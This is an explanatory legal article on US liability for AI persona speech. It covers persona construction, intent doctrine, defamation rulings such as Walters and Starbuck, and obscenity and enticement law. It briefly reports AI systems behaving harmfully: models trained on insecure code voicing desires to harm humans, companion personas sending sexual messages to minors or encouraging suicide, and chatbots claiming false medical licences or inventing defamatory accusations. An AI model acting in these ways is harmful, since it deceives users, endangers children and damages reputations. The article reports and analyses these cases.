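# Legal Liability for Harmful Speech Between People and AI Personas

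## What is a deployed persona, and who stands behind it?

An AI persona is a consistent character, with a name, a manner and often a voice or face, that an AI model presents to users. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, is one. Others imitate celebrities or fictional characters, and companion chatbots are personas for ongoing social or emotional conversation. People talk to them in private, sometimes for hours a day. Some of these conversations have contained speech that would be a crime or a civil wrong between two humans, such as sexual talk with a child or encouragement of suicide. Because a machine cannot go to prison or pay damages, courts and legislatures, above all in the United States, have to decide which people and companies are legally responsible for what it produces.

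A persona usually involves several parties. One company may train the model, another may offer the character to the public, and a teenager with a free account may have written the character's backstory. There is often a dispute from the start over which of them contributed the harmful part.

### How a persona is built

A deployed persona is produced by a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. The model is first trained on books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions, a phase called pre-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to predict such text by learning to simulate the people in it, with their goals and ways of talking. After pre-training, the model can produce a huge range of characters. To get a basic assistant, a company gives it the transcript of a conversation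 between a user and an "Assistant" and has it fill in the Assistant's lines.

Further training, called post-training, determines what that Assistant is like. The company reinforces the answers it wants and discourages the rest. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes one method. The researchers first write a constitution for the character by hand. They then generate pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the preferred answer in each pair, a technique called direct preference optimization. Finally, they have the model write introspective text and train it on that too. They did this for 11 personas, using small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google that anyone can download. A character made this way is part of the model itself, so deleting a paragraph of instructions does not remove it.

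Post-training can also produce traits that nobody asked for. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and the models then expressed desires to harm humans. They think the training made the Assistant more like a character who would do both, but they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains. Human-like manners may need no special training, since they appear to be the default according to *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from Anthropic, where the three work.

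This matters for lawsuits that treat a chatbot's human manner as a design choice. One is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in the case recounts her allegations that characters on the site Character.AI stuttered, used filler such as "Uhm" and showed an ellipsis that imitated typing. Somebody plainly chose to add the ellipsis. The stutter may also have been a choice, or it may have come from the training data.

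A written description defines the persona that the trained model plays. This description is often a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user may never see. With different instructions, the same model can play a tutor for one business and a vampire for another.

Memory then adds details from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved facts, the user's standing instructions, files and connected accounts such as Gmail. After a few months, two people who started with the same persona may be talking to rather different characters.

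Filters are separate checks on what the user types or what the model replies. Character.AI added both kinds for teenagers in December 2024, along with a separate model for users under 18. A persona may also have a voice and a face. Convai, which sells character-making tools, treats these as separate settings from the description in its guide *Creating a New Character*. A deployer may license either from a performer or a studio.

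### Who controls the layers

Character.AI and ChatGPT divide the work of creating a persona very differently. CNN (2025) contrasted the multi-purpose ChatGPT with Character.AI's range of chatbots, which often imitate celebrities and fictional figures. Users create these chatbots. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected 2.1 million of the chatbots' greetings, written by about a million users. A chatbot's creator can write a short description, which serves as a subtitle, and a greeting, which sets the scene for both the user and the model. The creator can also add a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000. Only 33% of the chatbots had a long description, and 4% had a definition.

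For a typical character, then, a user supplies a name and a scene, and the company's model supplies nearly everything after that. The complaint in *Garcia*, as the court summarized it, similarly alleged that custom characters "rely primarily" on Character.AI's programming and training data, whatever the author typed in. However, the figures from Lee and Joseph describe public pages and weight every character equally, regardless of how many visitors it has. Popular characters may depend more on what their authors wrote.

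The company can also change a character without touching its author's text. 404 Media reported that in 2026 Character.AI replaced several models that users liked with a set named Pipsqueak 2. One user called the new model "lobotomized" and said it tended to narrate action but rarely took part in dialogue. The company also decides who may talk to the characters, and in November 2025 it barred minors from open-ended chat. Users have some influence too. They can write a persona for themselves, which affects how characters respond, and every message they send steers the reply.

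OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, writes the assistant's standard character and runs the service. Users can pick a style such as Friendly, Efficient or Cynical, but according to OpenAI's help page, this doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. They can also write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes as a way to tell the assistant about themselves and how they would like it to answer.

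These settings rest on a ranking of instructions that OpenAI calls the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some rules are hard limits that neither users nor outside businesses can override, and others are defaults that they can. For example, the assistant should generally write a mocking "roast" for a user who asks for one, despite a default rule against abuse, but it should not help a user make a bomb. OpenAI (2025) publishes these rules in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version warns that the assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions, for example by giving advice on self-harm, and requires it to refuse or give a safer reply in specific categories.

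The rules partly describe behaviour that OpenAI is still aiming for. It concedes that its models do not yet fully follow them and that training can teach behaviour that contradicts them. A published rule against a harmful reply could help either side in a lawsuit, because it suggests both that the company did not want the reply and that it had foreseen it.

### The chain of parties

Six roles recur in disputes over personas, and one company often fills several of them.

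| Party | What it does | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying model | Character Technologies, and later also the makers of open models | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Offers the persona to the public | Character Technologies | OpenAI |
| Persona author | Writes the persona's description and instructions | Usually a user; the company for its default characters | OpenAI, with adjustments by the user |
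| Licensor | Lets others use a model, a fictional character, or a real voice or likeness under contract | Makers of open models; any rights owner who has agreed to a character or voice | Any performer or rights owner who has agreed to a voice or likeness |
| Platform | Hosts or distributes personas that others made | Character Technologies; Apple's and Google's app stores | App stores; OpenAI, for chatbots that users build and share |
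| User | Talks to the persona | Sometimes also its author | Also chooses a style and custom instructions |

In OpenAI's documents, a "developer" is a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's model, which makes it a "deployer" in the table's terms.

Roles also change over time. Character Technologies began as both developer and deployer. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, later told Wired that the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, Futurism reported. When one company deploys another's model, the deployer can blame the model, and the developer can blame whatever the deployer added to it. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which gives injured people a practical reason to seek compensation from other companies involved.

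Google's place in that chain is disputed. According to the *Garcia* complaint, the model behind Character.AI began at Google, where the two founders had worked. Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it took a non-exclusive licence to the startup's model in a $2.7 billion deal. On these allegations, Google was at different times a source of the technology, a supplier, an app store and a licensee. A Google spokesperson rejected this account in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, saying that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" Character.AI's app.

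### Some basic law

A single conversation can involve both a crime and a civil wrong, or tort. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and must prove beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring prison. A tort is an injury to a particular person, who sues, usually for money, and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. The main grades are intent, knowledge and recklessness (consciously running a serious risk). Some civil claims also require a state of mind, and the grade can decide the case. In Florida, for example, anyone who sues a company for aiding another's wrong must show that the company actually knew of it. In *Garcia*, the Florida district court used cases about banks and their fraudulent customers to distinguish actual knowledge from ignoring warning signs. A bank that disregarded "red flags"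 on an account did not have actual knowledge, but a bank whose fraud investigator had examined the accounts and found unusual activity plausibly did.

A claimant in a negligence case must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm, but need not prove a guilty mind. In Florida, someone owes a duty when their activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that they are in a position to control. Under strict product liability, the maker or seller of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if they were careful. But US courts generally do not count words and ideas as products, even when they appear in a printed book, which is itself a product. A claimant injured through a conversation has to overcome that rule to succeed in a product liability claim.

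Much of the case law on personas comes from rulings on motions to dismiss, which defendants file early in a lawsuit. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. A ruling that lets the case continue therefore doesn't establish that those facts are true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, so no jury tested the mother's allegations.

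Finally, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both criminal punishment and civil damages for what people say. The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*, states the usual rule that the amendment protects speech "save for a limited number of carefully defined exceptions". These exceptions include true threats, obscenity and incitement to imminent lawless action. Plenty of cruel or dangerous talk fits none of them. Whether a machine's output counts as speech at all is still in dispute.

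### Three directions of harm

In most of the lawsuits so far, the persona's words have harmed the user. No human composed those words. This makes a crime that requires intent hard to prove, because the prosecutor must show that someone who never saw the conversation had that intent. Negligence and product liability fit better, since neither requires anyone to have meant the words.

A persona's author complicates the question of who stands behind it. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI after characters on the site claimed to be licensed medical professionals. If an author wrote the false licence into a character's description, at least part of the lie came from a person. If the author typed only "psychiatrist", the model made up the licence, and the main question is again the role of the companies that trained and deployed it.

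Harmful speech can also come from the user, who may threaten a persona, solicit it for sex or ask it to join in a crime. The speaker then certainly has a human mind, but no human recipient is frightened or harmed. Whether the user has committed an offence depends on how the law defines the victim and whether it punishes attempts that could never have succeeded. What users write can also matter for the company, because it may give the company knowledge of a danger. OpenAI banned one user's ChatGPT account over posts with scenarios of gun violence, and its leadership decided not to alert the police. Months later, in February 2026, the same user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died.

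Finally, a user may use a persona against someone outside the conversation, for instance by having it draft threats to a former partner or by building a character that impersonates a real person. Character.AI removed a chatbot of Jennifer Ann Crecente, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, after her father alerted the company. These cases come closest to familiar law because the user has a state of mind that a court can examine, and the persona is an instrument, like a telephone or a printing press. It is harder to say what the companies owe the target, who never accepted their terms of service, saw no warning and cannot stop the harm by logging off.

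## Whose intent counts when the speaker is a machine?

A prosecutor usually has to prove that the same defendant committed the forbidden act and had a guilty mind. A man who urges a friend to kill somebody supplies both the words and the intention. With an AI persona, the words and the intention are separated. The model produces the words, but the state cannot charge it because it is not a legal person. The people who trained and deployed it are legal persons, but they seldom know of the particular sentence and may have tried to prevent sentences like it.

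The gap is widest for offences that require purpose, such as criminal solicitation, where the speaker must intend the crime to take place. It narrows where recklessness is enough, and closes in negligence claims, where the only question is whether the company took reasonable care. Liability therefore depends largely on which mental state a claim requires and which human must have had it.

### Who is acting?

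A court must decide whose act it is judging before it can ask about intent. On 4 August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, answered that question for an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. The assistant is part of Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Amazon tried to block it, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store during the case. The appeals court lifted that order because it found Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all.

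The decision depended on how the software works, as described in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They ruled out the assistant as the one gaining access because the statute applies to persons and the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

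The court limited its holding to "access" under the hacking law and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026).

The reasoning applies well to speech when a user has a persona write threats to a former partner, because the user gives the orders, much as a Comet user does. It applies much less well when a companion chatbot sends sexual messages to a teenager, because the teenager may not have asked for them and the company decided how the persona would talk. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to facilitate its users' acts. He suggests that the provider becomes the legally relevant actor past some point, which nobody has yet defined.

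### Finding a human with a guilty mind

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. If a poisoner has an unsuspecting waiter serve a fatal drink, the poisoner is guilty of murder and the waiter, an "innocent agent", is not. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, holds liable anyone who, with the required state of mind, causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the forbidden act. Federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

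Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, applied this idea to machines in his 2010 article *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, which proposed three models. In the one he called perpetration-via-another, the AI resembles a small child whom an adult uses to commit a crime. The guilty party is the programmer who designed the AI to offend or the user who ordered it to. This model would cover someone who writes a persona in order to groom children. If the AI is just a tool, a prosecutor hardly needs the doctrine, since the user commits the crime with the tool. Either way, a human must have wanted the offence. That excludes a company that only wanted its users to keep chatting, and a persona author who wrote a name and a greeting and left the rest to the AI.

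Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model covers cases in which nobody planned what the AI did. It borrows from accomplice law, under which a person who joins in one crime can sometimes be guilty of a further crime that was its foreseeable result. Programmers or users would be liable for an offence they should have foreseen, but those who were merely careless could be guilty only of offences for which negligence is enough. Someone who used the AI to commit one crime and got another would be liable for both. Few speech offences can be committed negligently, so the model adds little to the case against an ordinary developer.

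Recklessness is a more promising standard because it doesn't require that anyone wanted the harm. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish threats if the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening. By analogy, an executive might be reckless if they read reports that a persona was urging users to hurt themselves and left it running unchanged. The difficulty is deciding how specific the warning must be. Every developer knows that its model will sometimes produce something terrible, so if that general knowledge were enough, every launch would be reckless. Under a rule that required knowledge of the exact sentence, almost no company could be found reckless.

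A warning also has to reach the right person. Under a rule that the Supreme Court adopted in 1909, a company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code is narrower for most serious crimes, requiring that the board or a senior manager authorised, requested or recklessly tolerated the offence. Both rules depend on a human being's fault, and a model is not an employee. In a large company, the tester who saw the dangerous replies may have had no power to stop the release, and the manager with that power may not have seen them. Some federal courts have added together what different employees knew, but they have been more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind into an intention that no single employee had.

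In civil cases, vicarious liability can make a company liable without proof that any manager was culpable. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The rule does not directly cover a chatbot that replaced a human adviser, because the employer's liability derives from the employee's own wrong, and a persona cannot commit a wrong that requires intent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. A court that wanted to treat the chatbot like the adviser would have to extend the rule by analogy.

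### Could the AI itself be guilty?

Hallevy's direct liability model would hold the AI itself criminally liable, alongside any guilty humans. Hallevy argues that criminal law requires only specific mental elements, not moral understanding. On this view, a machine has knowledge if it takes in and processes factual data, and it has intent if it acts towards a goal. Courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own. Hallevy suggests deleting the AI in place of the death penalty and taking it out of service for a period in place of prison.

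Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, deny that present AI systems have intentions as humans do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite some contrary evidence from experiments in which autonomous AI agents kept to goals and developed strategies. But even an AI that had intentions would be hard to punish. It has no money to pay a fine, and it is unclear what a court would sentence, because one model can play thousands of characters at once. A court could order a character's description deleted, but this would leave the model unchanged. Deleting the model would remove all its other characters too, and the company, which the court could have fined instead, would bear the financial loss.

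Another weakness of the comparison with corporations is that AI agents sometimes have no human officeholder acting for them. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have for two millennia acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Even so, in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

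Gervais and Nay would assign intent and responsibility for an AI's conduct without deciding whether the AI is a legal person. A court would weigh several factors to decide whether to treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and could then attribute it to a developer, deployer or user. This could help a claimant whose tort claim requires intent. It is harder to defend in a criminal trial, where the defendant could go to prison for an intention that the court had constructed and no human had held.

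### Standards that do not depend on intent

Ayres and Balkin, of Yale Law School, think searching for a guilty mind is the wrong approach. They compare AI programs to agents that act for others and create risks but have no intentions. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by replacing its staff with software. They therefore propose that using an AI in place of a human should not lower anyone's duty of care.

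Courts could address intent in two ways, both already familiar to lawyers. They could ascribe intentions to an AI program, presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They could also hold the people and companies behind it to an objective standard. Where a human speaker would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the designers and deployers of an AI would have to behave reasonably. Anyone who used an AI for work that already carries a higher duty, such as that of a trustee or other fiduciary, would have to meet that higher duty.

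Ayres and Balkin base their position on the reason the law protects human speakers so generously. In *Counterman*, Justice Elena Kagan explained that people who fear punishment for a misjudged remark may keep lawful opinions to themselves too. A state-of-mind requirement gives them room for error. A program has no such fear and no political liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the requirement to it.

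But the company that would pay the damages can be deterred, and it might respond by blocking lawful conversations that its users value. Ayres and Balkin reply that constitutional protection is generally the same whether a court considers the rights of speakers or those of listeners. That may work against them, because a public figure suing over a false statement would then have to meet the same demanding requirement whether the statement came from a newspaper or a chatbot. Their proposal also concerns what the law should be, and a judge cannot drop the intent element from a criminal statute just because the defendant used a machine.

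Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets the defendant show that another person or company was at fault. A letter urging the governor to sign the bill, published by the University of San Diego (2025), described it as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

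California's AB 316 bars a company from defending itself by blaming the chatbot, but a plaintiff must still prove that the company is liable, including any required state of mind. A deployer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a persona's reply, or that the developer or the user caused the harm. The law applies only to civil claims, so prosecutors cannot use it.

### Defamation as the test case

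Defamation cases, which concern false statements that harm someone's reputation, have tested these ideas further than cases about any other speech claim. Private individuals generally have to prove that the defendant was negligent, while public figures have to prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false, and it doesn't require spite.

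The first major US ruling was *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia trial court on 19 May 2025. Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after more questions it produced a summary containing an accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was fictitious, and he never published it.

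The court gave OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning at length. One ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, he had seen its warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data.

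Another ground was fault. The court found that Walters, a public figure, had not proved even negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Instead, he argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would produce falsehoods. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, since no developer could then operate such a model, however careful it was. On actual malice, Walters did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. He also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false. Finally, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

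These facts made it an easy case for OpenAI. The only known reader was a sceptical journalist with inside knowledge of the dispute, so the court did not have to decide what happens when an ordinary user believes a chatbot or repeats its output to others. Walters also offered no evidence about safer designs. The post on Eric Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed. Ayres and Balkin would not give disclaimers that much effect. They compare a model that defames people to a defectively designed product, and under product liability law a warning does not excuse a careless design.

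In a later case, the conservative activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck had warned Google before he sued it. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court opinion of 24 July 2026, recounts his allegations. In December 2023 he complained on the social network X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee corresponded with him about it. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini in February 2024, and he complained on X again that month. Google's legal department received written complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

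He is suing over 22 outputs dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, a fictitious criminal record and the claim that he took part in the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google did not contend that any of them were true. It asked the court to dismiss the case because, among other things, he had not adequately alleged who received the statements or that Google acted with actual malice.

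Both sides accepted for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck was a public figure, so he had to show actual malice. When the defendant is an organisation, a claimant must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Showing that the company as a whole had the relevant information is not enough. Prosecutors face the same obstacle with corporate crime. The court acknowledged that there was hardly any case law on how the rule works when an AI produced the statement.

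Judge Meghan Adams nonetheless let the case proceed. She thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She also declined to assume that the legal department played no part in that work. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, including evidence about the warnings users saw. Walters's case had also survived a motion to dismiss, according to a brief he filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), and he lost 16 months later.

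As part of his case, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had itself admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disliked politically, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. The judge called the engineered-bias theory sensational but would not disregard it before seeing any evidence. The admissions are weak evidence, because a chatbot normally has no record of what it told other users, and its account of its own design may be as fictitious as its account of Starbuck's criminal record. They counted because, at this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether success is possible, while federal judges ask whether it is plausible. Volokh and Bambauer (2026), in *Can AI Libel You?*, describe Delaware's rules as unusually permissive.

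The court left most of the hard questions for later, including the effect of Google's disclaimers, which it had no evidence about. It did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can. The court also had not seen the letters, whose contents may determine what Google knew. A letter about only the Capitol riot would give Google good reason to expect that falsehood again, but it would be much weaker proof that anyone at Google knew the AI would later produce a story about Starbuck shooting a man in the leg, the last of the 22 outputs. Starbuck would then have to argue that Google was reckless about whatever its AI produced about him, because it knew the system kept generating false accusations and left it running. A private individual would usually need to prove only negligence, but would still need evidence of what a careful developer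 would have done, which Walters did not produce.

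## When does sexual conversation with a persona break the law?

Sexual conversation between an adult and a persona is usually legal in the United States. The First Amendment protects sexual speech among adults unless it is obscene, and very little speech meets the legal definition of obscenity. The law is much stricter about sexual talk with children. But the main federal offence, enticing a minor, requires a person who acts knowingly, so the law has a gap when a machine is talking to the child.

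### Adults and obscenity

The Supreme Court set out the current test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, restated it in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a case about AI-generated images. Material is obscene only if it meets all three parts:

1. An average person who applies contemporary community standards would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
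2. The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable state law specifically defines.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Text alone can meet this test. The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same day as *Miller*, that a book without pictures can be obscene. Prosecutors still occasionally bring cases over text alone. In 2022, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld convictions of a man whose website published written stories about the sexual abuse of children.

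The test is awkward to apply to role-play because the "work as a whole" is harder to define for a conversation than for a book. A conversation with a companion chatbot can run for months and be mostly about the user's day at work. If the work is the entire history, the sexual passages may be a small part of it, but a prosecutor would presumably treat a single evening's session as the work. It is also unclear how a jury should apply community standards to a text that only one person was meant to read.

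The nearest precedent is *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), which involved a company that sold sexual telephone recordings. The Supreme Court held that Congress could ban obscene recordings but could not ban merely indecent ones for adults. A paid erotic persona is a similar business, except that nobody at the company has heard the message in advance. This matters because the defendant in an obscenity case must have known the nature of the material, though not that it was legally obscene. A company that sells explicit role-play knows roughly what its personas produce, but a company that offers a tutoring persona may not know that it has produced explicit material despite its filters.

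Users have some protection under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. Later decisions held that this right does not extend to buying, selling or importing obscene material, or to carrying it across state lines.

Someone who runs an open model on a home computer and keeps the transcript is therefore close to Stanley's position. A customer of an online service faces more legal risk, because federal law also forbids knowingly receiving obscene matter through an interactive computer service. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another federal appeals court upheld convictions under that law for text-only emails. The customer may therefore have a right to keep a transcript but not to obtain it. Prosecutors rarely pursue adults for privately reading about other adults, so the risk to most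 users is theoretical. The company that transmits the text cannot rely on *Stanley*.

### A lower threshold for minors

Speech that is lawful for adults can be obscene for children. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who sold a 16-year-old boy magazines that any adult could legally buy. Many states now have a "harmful to minors" standard, which applies the *Miller* test with minors in mind, including whether the work has serious value for them. Explicit role-play that the First Amendment protects for a 30-year-old may have no protection when the user is 13. According to *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, sexual content is the only kind of content that can be protected for adults but not for minors.

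A service can't apply separate standards to adults and children unless it knows which users are children. Texas requires certain websites to verify that their visitors are adults, and the Supreme Court upheld its law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test, because it found that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the Court applied a stricter test in 2004 to a federal law with a similar purpose.

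*Paxton* makes age checks for erotic personas much easier to defend in court, but the Texas law probably does not cover most chatbots. It applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors (Lennett and Lima-Strong, 2025, *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*). A dedicated erotic companion would probably exceed that share, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT almost certainly would not. The share is also hard to measure for chatbots because they generate material on request.

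The ruling also does not approve age checks for every risk that a persona poses. The EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the decision, argues that its reasoning covers only certain sexual material. A state that wanted to keep teenagers off companion chatbots to prevent emotional dependence would need another justification.

### The federal offences

Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly transfer obscene matter to someone the sender knows is under 16. A company may well know a user's age from the date of birth the user entered, but it is less likely to know what the persona sent. The statute also covers only "obscene" matter, not the broader category of matter "harmful to minors", so it excludes much sexual talk that no adult should have with a child.

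Enticement is the more serious offence, with a minimum sentence of ten years. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2422(b), it covers anyone who uses the mail, or a means of interstate commerce such as the internet, and "knowingly persuades, induces, entices, or coerces" a person under 18 to engage in illegal sexual activity, or attempts to do so. A human adult who grooms a child online can meet every element of the offence, but some elements are missing when a persona produces the same messages.

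The offender must be a person, which excludes the persona but not the company. Internet use is easy to prove, and so is a teenage victim's age, but many courts also require proof that the defendant knew or believed the victim was under 18.

The sexual activity must be something for which a person could be charged with a crime. Most role-play describes acts that nobody can carry out, because the character has no body. A persona that urged a child to meet an adult for sex would come much closer to meeting this requirement. So would one that urged a child to make sexual images of themselves, because the federal definition of such activity includes producing those images and does not require physical contact.

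Even then, someone must have knowingly persuaded the child. The persona cannot meet that requirement, and neither can anyone at the company who did not know of the conversation. Charging an attempt would not help the prosecutor, because attempt requires intent.

The hardest case is a company whose manager reads reports that a character keeps asking children for sexual images and leaves it running. The manager is arguably reckless, but enticement requires more than recklessness. A prosecutor would have to show that leaving the character online amounted to knowingly persuading children, which would stretch the statute considerably. The GUARD Act, proposed in Congress, and several states' companion-chatbot laws address this gap by placing duties directly on companies.

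Existing law works better against a person who uses the persona as a tool, for instance by steering it towards a particular child, because that person has the required intent.

### When the child is the persona

If an adult has a sexual conversation with a persona that presents itself as a child, but knows that it is an AI, the enticement statute does not apply because there is no child to persuade. The adult is not guilty of an attempt either, since that would require believing that the persona was a real minor. If the app labels its characters as AI, the label is very strong evidence that the user knew.

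Prosecutors could in principle use obscenity law, since written stories about child sexual abuse have led to convictions. Those cases are stronger when the defendant published the stories. A private exchange with a company's server is more like writing down a fantasy than publishing one, and the First Amendment gives considerable protection to private thoughts. But the user still sends and receives text over the internet, and *Stanley* does not protect that. A deployer can close the user's account whether or not the conversation was illegal.

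The result is different if the adult believes the persona is a real child. Police officers have posed as children online for decades, and appeals courts have repeatedly upheld convictions for attempted enticement where the supposed victim was an adult officer. The crime depends on what the defendant intended and believed, and neither changes if software replaces the officer. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that the company Massive Blue was already selling American police forces AI personas for undercover work, including one that posed as a 14-year-old boy.

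AI decoys raise new problems with entrapment. In federal court, an entrapment defence succeeds when the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court threw out a man's conviction after government agents had spent more than two years sending him mail to interest him in illegal pornography. A model that tends to keep conversations going might bring up sex first, or continue after the suspect tried to change the subject, and it could do this with hundreds of people at once. The police could hardly disclaim its messages, since they chose to deploy it. Defence lawyers will want the decoy's instructions and complete logs, and perhaps the model itself, which the vendor may have replaced by trial.

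Suspects could also say they thought they were talking to a bot. Defendants in ordinary stings already claim they thought the "child" was an adult playing a role, and juries often disbelieve them. The bot claim becomes more plausible as AI characters become more common. Prosecutors can answer it with evidence that the suspect asked for proof of identity or travelled to a meeting.

### Images

The rules change when a persona generates pictures, because federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction. Courts and officials increasingly call it child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. The First Amendment does not protect CSAM that shows a real child, even if it is not obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that the images record a child's abuse and that selling them encourages more abuse. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states punish possession even at home,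 despite *Stanley*.

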